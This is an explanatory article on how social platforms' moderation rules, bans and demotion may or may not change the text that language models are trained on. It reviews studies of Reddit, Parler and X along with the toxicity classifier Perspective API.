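# How a social platform's moderation choices propagate into models trained on its data

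## From a platform rule to a model's answer

Large language models learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text, some of which comes from forums, comment sections and social networks. The companies that run these platforms decide what people may post and what stays up. Moderation refers to both the rules on posts and accounts and the actions that enforce them.

Researchers noticed some years ago that control over online text might affect the models trained on it. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) argued this about government censorship in China, and *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) listed the censoring of web text among the factors that can affect a model's quality. *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022) extended the point to an ordinary platform in a study of the volunteers who moderate Reddit, a site made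 up of thousands of topic communities. It notes that Reddit data contributed to GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. In one community, the moderators had filtered out most of the comments users submitted, so any text collected from that community reflected their choices.

The propagation claim is that when a platform changes its rules, models trained on its posts behave differently.

### What a platform can do to a post

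Platforms have more options than deleting things, and the options leave very different traces in the text.

| Action | Effect on the stored text |
|---|---|
| Remove a post | The text leaves the public page; copies that others made earlier survive |
| Ban an account | New posts from that account stop; old ones vanish or stay, depending on the platform |
| Close a community | A whole archive leaves public view at once, and nobody adds to it |
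| Demote a post | The text stays up, but fewer people see it and so fewer reply |
| Label a post | The text stays up beside a notice, which a collector of text may or may not copy |
| Redefine what the rules forbid | Nothing changes on the day; later removals and later writing do |

Deplatforming covers the second and third rows, bans on accounts and closures of communities. Demotion is the fourth.

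Text that moderators remove can still reach model developers. For *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019), researchers collected 2,831,664 comments that moderators had removed from 100 Reddit communities and published the whole set, so a developer could download a dataset made up entirely of rejected comments.

A new definition can change how a lot of unchanged text is classified. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a collection of 50,000 social media posts in which a policy change altered the correct label for 10,000. This one-in-five share is a poor guide to the effect of a typical rule change, since the researchers built the collection to test a moderation system. But it does show that the platform decides what counts as "violating content" and can change that decision.

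Rules also affect people who never break them. *X-pressing Intimacy* (2026), a study of how users wrote about their mental health around the time Elon Musk bought Twitter, cites earlier work on Tumblr's 2018 ban on adult content. After the ban, some users moved elsewhere and others stopped using the site. This effect is harder to measure than removal because posts that were never written can't be counted.

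### One post, followed to an answer

Suppose a commuter posts sixty words on a public platform about a plan to close a tram line, calling the city councillors idiots, and the moderators leave the post up.

Some weeks later a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, saves the page. (The platform might instead sell the text under a licence.) The copy joins a pool of raw text, which a developer processes into a corpus, the collection of text used to train a model. *OLMo* (2024), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists six steps: filtering by language, filtering by quality, filtering by content, removing duplicates, mixing the sources, and tokenization, which cuts text into the word-sized or smaller pieces, called tokens, that a model works with. Our commuter's post could be removed at several of these steps. A quality filter may reject it because it is short,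 and the content filter may reject it because it contains the word "idiots". If two hundred neighbours pasted the same complaint, the developer may keep only one copy.

Mixing then determines how much the remaining documents count in training. For a later model in the same family, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and a training mix of about 6 trillion. Such a mix leaves out some documents and can repeat others.

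Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Training thus lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all the tokens xₜ in the corpus. The tram post contributes perhaps 80 tokens, about one part in 74 billion of the 5.9 trillion that Ettinger and colleagues used for pretraining. A platform's rules can therefore influence a model only by shifting a great many posts in the same direction.

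Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text in the manner of its corpus and might continue a sentence about councillors much as the commuter did. Developers rarely release a base model to the public as a chatbot without first applying post-training, which shapes how the model answers. Olmo 3's "Think" version went through three rounds of post-training, first on worked examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with rewards for the answers it produced. Post-training took about 9 days for the larger model, against about 47 for everything before it, but that is enough to teach a model not to insult councillors, whatever the corpus contained.

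Other layers can affect the answer when somebody uses the product. Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* names two, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer gives the model before each conversation) and guardrails (filters that block certain requests or replies). Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means fetching text for the model to read while it answers. So if a visitor asks what locals think about the tram line, the commuter's view could reach the answer in two ways. Training on many such posts may have slightly shaped the model's weights, or the chatbot may have just run a search and found the post itself. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state media in web data, opens by noting that models learn from the open web and now also retrieve from it.

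### The claim in four premises

The propagation claim concerns the weights, and it holds only if four things are true.

1. The rule change alters the text that people write and the platform keeps.
2. Enough of that text reaches the corpus.
3. The altered corpus gives a model that behaves differently.
4. The difference survives post-training, filters and prompts.

Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. For the first, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change on the affected platform with the change over the same months on an unaffected one, so that they don't mistake the effect of a heated election, say, for the effect of a rule. The second depends on provenance, the record of where training text came from, when someone collected it and on what terms. Researchers can test the third with an ablation, an experiment in which they train otherwise matched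 models with one part of the data removed or changed. For the fourth, they have to test the finished product and find a way to separate the effects of its layers.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) examined DeepSeek, a Chinese model that withholds politically sensitive information. Its introduction leaves open whether the constraint comes from the training corpus, from later fine-tuning to fit a policy, or from a filter placed on top. The cause is hard to identify because the user sees the same omission in all three cases.

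The whole claim can be no more likely than its least likely premise, and it is usually less likely. If each of the four premises has an 80 per cent chance of holding when the earlier ones hold, the claim has a 41 per cent chance of being true. A developer can also deliberately interrupt the process. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language web text on certain topics because the developers judged that Russian law had made it one-sided by suppressing the alternatives. The rules on speech had plainly changed the text (premise 1), and the developers tried to stop the effect at premise 2.

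No published study appears to follow a single platform rule change through all four premises. The nearest work is about government censorship. Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words based on the words they appear near, from two Chinese-language encyclopedias. Baidu Baike operates under censorship, while the government regularly blocks Chinese Wikipedia but does not censor it. Words such as "democracy" and "freedom" had very different associations in the two. These results are for embeddings, though, and may not carry over to chatbots.

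Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) came much closer with the six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models*. They matched 3.1 million documents, 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of an open training corpus, to news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They then gave an open model, Llama 2 13B, extra pretraining on scripted news, followed by standard post-training in English. After 6,400 documents, the model's answers to Chinese-language questions were more favourable to China's government than the original's in almost 80 per cent of cases. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. In a further experiment, GPT-3.5, a commercial model, was more favourable when asked in Chinese than in English.

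This is good evidence that politically controlled text can influence a model, and it bears on premises 2, 3 and 4. But the pieces of evidence come from different models, and by the authors' own account, no single one is decisive. State control also differs from moderation. A state that scripts the news adds a large amount of text with one slant, whereas a platform that tightens or loosens a rule changes which of its users' own words remain. None of the six studies compares results from before and after a rule change.

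Two other influences on a chatbot's answers are easily confused with the effect of moderation on training data. The first is retrieval of live posts. A rule change can show up in answers within hours, because the search no longer finds a removed post or now finds one that the old rules would have caught. The model's weights don't change, and the effect ends when someone switches the search off. The second is a system prompt into which a developer writes opinions. Snoswell thinks such instructions were probably a key factor when Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, produced pro-Nazi posts in July 2025. A developer can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon without adding any posts to a training corpus. Waight and colleagues similarly distinguish direct control of a model from influence through the text around it. The distinction is hardest to see when one company controls both the platform and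 the model trained on it, because that company can use all of these routes and outsiders see only the answers.

### How researchers score toxicity

Much of the evidence on how moderation rules change text, and how that text affects models, relies on toxicity scores. These are numbers that an automatic classifier assigns to text to rate it for insults, threats, profanity or attacks on groups. For most of the past decade the classifier was Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* describes its purpose as predicting how other people in a conversation are likely to perceive a comment. It was a tool for moderators of comment sections, and model developers adopted it later. According to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), a Jigsaw manager named Google,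 Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had used it to test their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Jigsaw trained the API's toxicity classifier. Jigsaw first trained it on an equal mix of general web text in many languages and a set of about 4.6 billion comments and messages, typically from online forums. Jigsaw then trained it to score toxicity using 38 million records that human raters had labelled, which were heavily skewed towards English.

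The classifier's output is a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 does not mean that a comment is twice as nasty as one at 0.4, or that 80 per cent of readers would object to it. To use the scores as a filter, somebody has to choose a cut-off and drop every document that scores above it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, note that the tool's documentation recommends cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. They tested five between 0.3 and 0.95, and warn that "toxic" in their paper means only that a document triggered the classifier.

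In Jigsaw's own early tests of Perspective, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces such errors to the training set, where most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were labelled toxic, so the classifier learned to associate identity words with toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) collects many more cases from a review of 241 papers. The tool over-flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs (insults that the targeted group has taken over for its own use). It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It reads only the first 501 characters of a text, which is a serious limitation for filtering long documents. Ordinary readers also often disagree with its scores. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only half of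 the participants agreed about content that Perspective had rated 90 per cent likely to be toxic.

These errors matter more because researchers use the same classifier both to filter training text and to evaluate models. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective for filtering and 61 that used it for evaluation, and they object to this circularity. If the classifier wrongly removes a dialect from the training text and then lowers the model's score for using that dialect, the evaluation cannot reveal the mistake. The claim that moderation choices propagate into models has the same weakness, because a study of posts and a study of models can seem to confirm each other only because both used the same classifier.

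Perspective's scores also change over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective in February 2023 to rescore a standard set of about 100,000 text prompts that other researchers had scored with it by September 2020. The number of prompts classified as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676 because Jigsaw had retrained the classifier, often without telling users. When the team rescored the output of 37 language models on a public leaderboard, one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

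Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Platforms are turning to language models that apply a written policy, but these are not clearly better. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight of them on 300 posts containing slurs, some reclaimed and some hostile. Perspective ranked near the bottom, but no system agreed reliably with annotators from the communities concerned, and one flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

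Toxicity scores in the older literature are hard to compare across studies. A difference between two sets of posts is still meaningful if one team scored both with the same version of Perspective. But a difference between a toxicity rate from 2020 and one from 2024 may reflect a retrained classifier as much as a change in what people wrote, and after December nobody will be able to rescore the old text to check. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, so later tools will at least have a fixed baseline for that material.

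## What bans and stricter rules do to the text people write

When a platform closes a community, members who stay may write differently in its other communities, and those who leave may keep writing the same things elsewhere. A corpus drawn only from that platform loses the closed community and includes what the remaining members now write. A corpus drawn from the whole web may also include posts by those who left.

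Most of the evidence on stricter moderation comes from Reddit because Pushshift, an outside archive, kept nearly every public comment from 2005 until 2023, along with its author, forum and time. Researchers can use it to track an account before and after a ban.

### The text that disappears

In June 2020 Reddit changed its rules to forbid hateful content and closed about 2,000 forums, including r/The_Donald, for Donald Trump's supporters, and the left-wing r/ChapoTrapHouse. It did not ban their members. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, reconstructed the list of closed forums with more than 100 daily users and found 112. By the paper's averages, these forums together received roughly 313,000 comments a week, compared with about 35 million on the rest of Reddit. The average member used 12.7 slurs per 1,000 comments in these forums and 4.9 per 1,000 elsewhere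 on the site.

Many comments from the closed forums remained available through Pushshift. For *The Great Ban*, Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) later downloaded 8 million of them, from fifteen of the most popular forums. But Pushshift collected comments two to three months late, and Reddit cut off access to the forums when it banned them, so the archive is missing about eleven weeks of their comments, from mid-April to late June 2020. The ban also prevented whatever these forums would have produced afterwards.

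### Separating a rule from the news

It is harder to tell whether a rule changed what the remaining users write, because platforms often tighten their rules at heated moments. Reddit tightened its rules a month after George Floyd was killed, during nationwide protests. Difference-in-differences is meant to subtract the effect of such news.

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, makes a good worked example. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Apple and Google dropped Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. It came back a month later with stricter rules. Kumarswamy, Singhal and Nilizadeh (2025), in *Causal Insights into Parler's Content Moderation Shift*, collected 17.4 million posts that 432,654 users wrote over the following eleven months or so. They compared these with Parler posts from the eleven months before the shutdown, and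 used random samples of Twitter posts from both periods as the comparison. They scored every post with Perspective, counted scores below 0.5 as zero and averaged the results by day. Leaving out the constant, their equation is

Y = β₁T + β₂P + δTP + ε

Here Y is a day's average toxicity, T is 1 for Parler and 0 for Twitter, P is 1 after the change and 0 before it, and ε is the variation that the rest does not explain. β₁ is then the gap between the platforms before the change, β₂ is the change on Twitter, and δ is the extra change on Parler. The estimates were 0.1058, −0.0028 and −0.0814. If we set Twitter's earlier average at zero, they give the following:

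| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler | 0.1058 | 0.0216 | −0.0842 |
| Twitter | 0 | −0.0028 | −0.0028 |
| Gap between them | 0.1058 | 0.0244 | −0.0814 |

Parler's new rules, on this reading, closed about three quarters of the gap with Twitter.

The subtraction works only if the two platforms would have changed by the same amount without the new rules, which is doubtful. The earlier period includes the 2020 election and the Capitol attack. Both probably agitated Parler's users more than a random sample of Twitter's, so part of the fall may be Parler's users calming down. The method also assumes that Twitter's rules stayed the same, but Twitter banned Trump in January 2021. If the ban made Twitter posts milder, the study would understate the change on Parler, though Twitter's average hardly moved.

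A bigger worry is that the team could collect later posts from only about 11 per cent of the 4 million accounts in the original sample. The others had closed their accounts, gone private, changed their names or stopped posting. If the most toxic users were more likely to drop out, the later posts could look milder even though nobody wrote differently. The study would then be poor evidence about behaviour, but a corpus of Parler posts would get milder either way.

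*Vertical Governance of Online Speech* (McRae, 2025) examines posts on three conservative social networks before and after Google tightened its Play Store rules in July 2022. The new rules required apps carrying users' posts to do more to remove threats of violence and the denial of major tragic events. Gettr had a reason to comply because it was already in the store, and Truth Social did because it wanted to get in. Gab had no such reason, since it had been shut out since 2017. McRae compared the change in posts on Gettr and Truth Social with the change on Gab, and also compared users with more and less threatening histories. The study used Perspective's measure of threats to score 28 million posts from 62,000 users.

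The more threatening a user's earlier posts had been, the more their threat scores later fell on Gettr and Truth Social compared with Gab. Each additional standard deviation in the earlier score was associated with an extra drop of 44 per cent of the earlier average on Gettr and 26 per cent on Truth Social. The drop began within a week. Users who had often written about election fraud or the Capitol attack also wrote about them less. Threats fell similarly among Brazilian users of Gettr, so American news is unlikely to be the cause.

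But chance could explain part of this result. McRae classed users by their average score up to the date of the new policy. Anyone whose average was high partly by chance would tend to score lower afterwards, even with no new policy, and the drop would appear exactly at the cut-off date. Gab's users should show the same drop and mostly don't, but the analysis includes about 1,790 posts per user on Gab and only about 114 on Gettr, so chance affects the Gettr averages much more. Scores among less threatening users also drifted upwards over the same period, as expected if chance played a part. Google certainly did apply pressure. It rejected Truth Social's app in August 2022 over posts inciting violence and approved it in October. I expect some effect on the text, but perhaps well below 44 per cent.

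### What the remaining users write

The best-known result about users who stay on a platform after a ban comes from Reddit, which in 2015 closed a forum for ridiculing fat people and another for racist abuse of Black Americans. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) studied 22,211 people who had posted at least five times in the fat-shaming forum and 3,347 who had done so in the racist one. They matched each with a user of similar forums whose account had a similar age, number of posts and score from other users' votes.

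To measure hate speech, the team used software to pick out the 100 words most typical of each forum, then kept only those that people mostly used hatefully. This left 18 words for the fat-shaming forum and 23 for the racist one. After the bans, the gap in the use of these words between members and matched users shrank by 91 per cent for the fat-shaming forum and 81 per cent for the racist one. With the full lists of 100 words, it shrank by 82 and 59 per cent.

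Di Lizia and Shevchenko point out that the earlier figures include what members wrote inside the closed forums. Nobody could write there after they closed, so much of the drop may come from losing the forums' text. The word lists add to the problem because they come from those same forums. The study has stronger evidence on whether the abuse spread within Reddit. Members of the fat-shaming forum at least doubled their activity in 1,201 other forums, and members of the racist one did so in 275. The use of hate words did not rise significantly in those forums among either the newcomers or the existing users.

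In *The Great Ban*, Cima and colleagues compared only comments that people wrote outside the closed forums, so Di Lizia and Shevchenko are mistaken when they make the same objection to that study. Cima's team followed 16,828 core users, who had posted in at least one of the fifteen forums every month from December 2019 to March 2020. They scored the comments with Detoxify, an open classifier whose results closely track Perspective's. Those who stayed on Reddit were 6.6 per cent less toxic in the seven months after the ban than in the seven months before.

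A follow-up study, *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024), added a comparison group of 16,955 regular users from three large general forums and estimated the fall in toxicity at 4.1 per cent. It also found that 5 per cent of users became more than 70 per cent more toxic. Some of this may be ordinary fluctuation, since a few angry comments can raise a very low score by 70 per cent. Most of that 5 per cent did not become more active or attract more replies and votes.

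Di Lizia and Shevchenko's study of the 2020 ban, the largest so far, covers 1.86 billion comments and excludes the closed forums. It counts slurs from a dictionary because Perspective also gives high scores to plain swearing. They report that affected users wrote about 20 per cent fewer slurs per comment after the ban. The drop also appears among comments within the same discussion thread, so these users had not just moved to politer conversations.

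The 20 per cent figure comes from comparing the fall, 0.38 slurs per 1,000 comments, with the average in the paper's table, 1.86, which covers all users in the sample. But the affected users averaged 3.81 over the year, and the fall is about 10 per cent of that. A dictionary also misses new code words and hatred that people express politely.

The paper's tables suggest that the ban cut slurs on Reddit by roughly 5 to 7 per cent, mostly by closing the forums rather than by changing how their members wrote elsewhere. The closed forums had contained some 3,000 to 4,000 slurs a week, at 9 to 13 per 1,000 comments. Their members wrote about 1.8 million comments a week elsewhere, and the slur rate in those comments fell by 0.38 per 1,000, which removed about 700 more slurs a week. The rest of Reddit contained around 65,000 a week. The estimate is crude because the slur rates inside the forums are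 averages over users, not over comments.

Bans on individuals can also change what their followers write. According to Cima and colleagues, Jhaver and colleagues (2021) found that after Twitter banned three influencers, people talked about them less and their supporters became less toxic overall, though some supporters became much more active and toxic. Di Lizia and Shevchenko cite two studies with similar results: Müller and Schwarz (2023) on Trump's followers after Twitter deleted his account, and Thomas and Wahedi (2023) on the audiences of hate groups whose leaders Facebook had removed. Twitter banned Trump just after the Capitol attack, so, as in the Parler study, it is hard to separate the effect of the ban from the effect of the news.

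In a cleaner comparison, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) compared Facebook users whose posts scored just above the threshold for automated moderation with those whose posts scored just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike apart from the moderation. According to Di Lizia and Shevchenko, the moderated users broke the rules less often for a time afterwards.

Text can become less toxic but worse in other ways. A toxicity score would not register changes in political polarization or in the quality of the sources that users link to. Before Reddit closed r/The_Donald, it quarantined the forum, which hid it from search and made visitors click through a warning, and then restricted who could post. Cima and colleagues report that Trujillo and Cresci (2022) found that activity and toxicity fell, while political polarization rose and the news that users shared became less factual. On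 Parler, Kumarswamy and colleagues found fewer links to conspiracy sites and more factual sources on average, but also more links to sites that a rating service calls questionable. They had ratings for under 3 per cent of the links.

### Where the others go

Estimates of how many people leave vary considerably. After the 2015 bans, 21 per cent of the fat-shaming forum's members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10 per cent of matched users. For the racist forum, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent. After the 2020 ban, 15.6 per cent of the core users whom Cima and colleagues followed did not post in the next seven months, compared with 1.8 per cent of the comparison group. But Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no extra departures.

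The choice of comparison probably explains much of this disagreement. Cima and colleagues compared members of the closed forums with people who posted every month in Reddit's biggest forums, and such people rarely leave. Di Lizia and Shevchenko compared those members with everyone who had commented in early 2020, including many casual users who would have left anyway. Cima and colleagues also found that, in 14 of the 15 forums, the people who left had been more toxic than those who stayed, so their departure makes Reddit's text milder even if nobody else changes.

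The main objection to bans is that they only move toxic text to another site and may make it worse there. Chandrasekharan and colleagues largely accept that the text moves. They found that 1,536 usernames from the fat-shaming forum also appeared on Voat, a rival site where the banned communities had regrouped, and concluded that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem". McRae cites a study by Rizzi (2024) in which Twitter's stricter policy on hate speech reduced hate on Twitter but pushed some of it to Parler. If crawlers collect the new site, such a move could cancel the effect of the ban for a developer who trains on the whole web.

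The total amount of toxic text after a community moves to another site depends on both the number of posts and the share that are toxic. If the community writes 60 per cent less, the toxic share has to rise to two and a half times its earlier level to keep the total the same. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied r/The_Donald and r/incels, a forum hostile to women, after both had moved to sites of their own. In Cima and colleagues' summary, users became drastically less active after the move, while one group became much more toxic and radical. Such a group can make its site more frightening to read while producing less toxic text overall than before.

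After the 2020 ban, core users produced roughly a tenth less toxicity than expected on the rest of Reddit. The number of comments they wrote there fell to 68 per cent of its earlier level, against 72 per cent in the comparison group, so they wrote about 6 per cent less than expected. Their comments were also 4.1 per cent less toxic on average, even including those from users who became much more toxic. Multiplying 0.94 by 0.96 gives 0.90 of the expected toxicity.

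Di Lizia and Shevchenko's results are less favourable. They found that the closed forums' most devoted members wrote more elsewhere on Reddit, by 5 per cent according to their results section and 10 per cent according to their introduction. These members also used 10 per cent fewer slurs per comment, so their total number of slurs fell by about 5 per cent if the lower figure is right and stayed almost unchanged if the higher one is. Neither calculation suggests that the total rose on Reddit, but neither includes what people wrote after leaving the site.

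The evidence from other sites is mixed. In a 2023 study, Horta Ribeiro and others found that Parler's users did not become less active on fringe social media overall after the site went offline in 2021, so a shutdown does not guarantee a fall in volume. Mekacher and colleagues found that polarized users who moved from Twitter to Gettr were less toxic there, probably because they met fewer opponents to argue with. Among 2,555 people with accounts on both Gettr and Gab, McRae found no sign that users affected by Google's policy on Gettr took their threats to Gab. McRae matched the accounts by username, which misses anyone who picked a new name.

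The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that bans make the internet as a whole less toxic, since no study has totaled what banned communities wrote everywhere they went. It is much weaker for text from the platform that imposed the ban, where the closed forums produce no more text, the most toxic members are more likely to leave, and the others become slightly less toxic.

### Toxic comments and training text

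These researchers chose measures to test whether moderation reduces abuse. Cima and colleagues analysed toxicity by user, and Kumarswamy and colleagues averaged it by day. Pretraining weights text by token, so somebody who writes 10,000 long comments influences a model far more than somebody who writes ten short ones. A ban that lowers the average user's toxicity by 4 per cent could therefore change the toxicity of the text as a whole by more or less than that.

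The studies also cover little of what a model might learn from the text besides insults. Di Lizia and Shevchenko come closest to a broader description. They found that after the ban, affected users' comments grew by about 1.4 characters on an average of 138, and the number of links in them did not change. They are still working on measures of vocabulary, and without those, it is hard to say whether the ban changed the opinions, subjects or dialects in Reddit's text.

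Most of the Reddit studies follow users for six or seven months after a ban, but a corpus can include many years of posts. A developer who used all of Pushshift's archive would get fifteen years of Reddit from before the 2020 ban and about three from after it. The archive also still contains most of the closed forums' comments.

None of these teams trained a model on the text they collected. Pushshift's data would allow an ablation using the same people's comments from before and after June 2020.

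## What looser rules do, and why hiding a post is not deleting it

When a platform loosens its rules, posts that moderators would once have removed stay up, and banned users may come back. Other users may start posting things they used to keep to themselves, and some of the people they target may stop posting. The best-documented case is Twitter, which Elon Musk bought on 27 October 2022 and later renamed X.

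### What X changed

X changed its penalties much more than its definitions. *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) gives the order of events. Within days of the purchase, X dropped its policy on COVID-19 misinformation and began to demote hateful posts instead of removing them. A general amnesty restored most of the accounts Twitter had suspended. In April 2023, X deleted its ban on referring to transgender people by the wrong gender (misgendering) or by a former name (deadnaming). A few months later, it dropped its rules on misinformation about wars and disasters and on false claims about election results.

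*Two years after the takeover* (2024), from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, compares Twitter's old rules with X's new ones. X kept the ban on attacking people for their race, religion, sexual orientation and similar characteristics, and widened its rules on child abuse. But it softened the penalties. For example, Twitter permanently suspended users after more than five violations of its election policy, whereas X mostly limits the reach of such posts or labels them.

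X tightened some rules and loosened others. HIIG found that X had broadened its ban on violent threats, while the news network Global Voices reports that an edit in October 2023 narrowed the ban and softened its penalties. Both may be right, since HIIG compares the rules over two years and Global Voices examines a single edit. In November 2025, X expanded its election policy again (Sifaoui, 2025, *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy*).

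The enforcement figures changed more than the written rules did. Twitter suspended 104,565 accounts for hate speech in the first half of 2022, according to Stray. X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024* gives 2,326 for the second half of 2024. Social Media Today puts the 2022 figure at 111,000, but the fall is about 98 per cent either way. Some of the fall could be due to classification, because X also suspended 937,892 accounts for abuse and harassment in late 2024, and these may include hateful users.

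X's report also shows how far labels have replaced removal. In the second half of 2024, X removed or labelled 6,068,219 posts for hateful conduct. The report separates removals from labels only for hate, abuse and harassment combined, where X removed 1,114,206 posts and labelled 6,443,330. Even if all those removals were for hate, X left up about 82 per cent of the hateful posts it acted on. Across all its rules except those on spam, X removed about 3.3 million posts in that half-year. Twitter had made users remove 6.5 million in the first half of 2022, according to ABC News' *X releases its first transparency report since Elon Musk's takeover*.

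### Did people write more hateful posts?

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, measured hate speech in English from 1 January 2022 to 9 June 2023. During five random five-minute intervals each day, they collected posts containing words from a list of hateful terms. They then used Perspective to discard posts that scored below 0.7 for toxicity or above 0.3 for sexual content. They read 100 posts from before this filtering and found 44 clearly harmful, compared with 91 of 100 from after it. As a baseline, they collected posts containing the common words "thing", "any" and "tell".

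The estimated weekly number of hateful posts rose by about 50 per cent after the purchase, from 2,179 to 3,246. Excluding the worst week, the rise was 44 per cent. Baseline posts increased by 8 per cent, so hateful posts grew by about 38 per cent relative to ordinary ones, which is the more useful figure for studying training text. Posts with transphobic slurs rose most, from 115 to 418 a week. Posts with racist slurs rose by 42 per cent and those with homophobic slurs by about 30 per cent.

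The team estimated these totals from small samples. Its sampling rate implies that the samples contained roughly 38 hateful posts a week before the purchase and 56 after it. The totals are also far smaller than X's own count of about 233,000 posts a week that it acted on for hateful conduct in late 2024, which covers all languages and uses X's own definition. The study is therefore better evidence that hateful posts increased than of how many there were. Like the slur counts on Reddit, it also misses code words.

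Weekly likes on hateful posts rose by 70 per cent, though the paper's abstract describes this as a doubling. Most of the increase came from the larger number of hateful posts, since average likes per post rose only from 2.4 before the purchase to 2.7 after it. The paper is inconsistent about likes on baseline posts, which rose by 4 per cent according to its introduction, 24 per cent according to its results section and 32 per cent if calculated from its weekly averages. Likes on hateful posts grew faster by any of these figures, but the gap may be much smaller than the introduction suggests.

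Hickey and colleagues do not claim that X's policies caused any of this. The rise began shortly before Musk bought the company, perhaps because users expected him to relax the rules, and US midterm elections followed soon after the purchase. The largest spike came in April 2023, when the beer brand Bud Light faced a boycott over an advertisement featuring a transgender influencer. X deleted its misgendering rule, the main change to its definition of hate speech, in the same month, so the effect of that change is very hard to isolate. The baseline doesn't solve this problem because it consists of other posts on X rather than posts on an unaffected platform.

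Stray reviews several other counts with similar difficulties. One rose from 84 tweets an hour containing hateful terms in the week before the purchase to 398 an hour just after midnight on 28 October, but soon fell back. Another, of antisemitic posts, also rose and was still elevated in February 2023. Stray concludes that people did write more hate speech for a time, and that political events seem to have mattered more than the change of owner.

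Premise 1, however, covers the text a platform keeps as well as the text people write. The evidence on what people write is ambiguous, but it is fairly clear that X keeps more of it. Because X removes fewer posts and suspends far fewer people for hate, it would hold more hateful text than under the old penalties even if its users wrote exactly as before. None of these studies counts what the reinstated accounts wrote after they returned.

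The mix of people posting on X also changed. Hickey and colleagues cite research showing that many environmental activists became less active there after the purchase and that many users moved to rival platforms. These changes could alter the subjects and opinions in X's text without affecting a count of slurs.

### X's case that fewer people saw the hate

X calls its approach "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", and defends it with figures on views. In November 2022 Musk posted a graph showing that views of hate speech had fallen by a third from their level before the surge. X published neither a method nor a definition of hate speech, and Stray could find only one later update, from March 2023. That month Sprinklr, an analytics firm, reported on posts from January and February that contained any of about 300 slurs listed by Twitter. The posts it classed as toxic received a third as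 many views as the others. In July 2023 X reported that it had labelled more than 700,000 hateful posts and that such posts had 81 per cent less reach than a "healthy" post.

The Sprinklr result, which Stray regards as apparently direct evidence that demotion worked, is weaker than it looks. It compares two kinds of post at one time, and hateful posts may always have been less popular. Likes in Hickey and colleagues' data suggest they were. Before the purchase, the average hateful post received 2.4 likes against 9.3 for a baseline post, or 26 per cent as many. Afterwards the figures were 2.7 and 10.0, or 27 per cent. Likes are only a rough guide to views, but a working demotion system should have lowered that ratio. The 81 per cent figure has the same weakness, since X did not report how many views the labelled posts would have received without their labels.

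X holds data that would settle much of this dispute. It cut off academic access while Hickey's team was still collecting posts, and its commercial packages with large samples start at $42,000 a month. The European Commission has fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the access that EU law requires.

For training, it matters more whether a post stays up at all. Stray describes two tests in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, reported hateful posts to X in 2023. In the first, X had not acted on 99 per cent of the posts after four days. In the second, 86 per cent of 300 posts were still up after a week. CCDH chose the posts, so these percentages may not apply to all hateful posts on X, but a collector could have copied the ones that stayed up.

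### Ten views and ten million

Suppose two hateful posts are each 50 tokens long. X demotes one, and it gets 10 views, while the other gets 10 million. If a training corpus includes each stored post once, both supply 50 tokens and count equally in training. If moderators had removed the demoted post before anyone copied it, it would have supplied no tokens.

Popularity can still affect the corpus indirectly. A post with 10 million views may attract thousands of replies and quotations, and other sites may copy it. A developer who removes duplicates will drop most of the copies but keep the replies.

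A developer can also select posts by popularity, and demotion then affects the model much as it affects readers. If the developer samples in proportion to views, a post with 10 views has a millionth of the weight of one with 10 million. A minimum number of likes excludes less popular posts entirely. The hateful posts that Hickey and colleagues studied averaged 2.7 likes after the purchase, so a minimum of 10 would exclude at least 73 per cent of them, however the likes were distributed. It would also exclude many ordinary posts.

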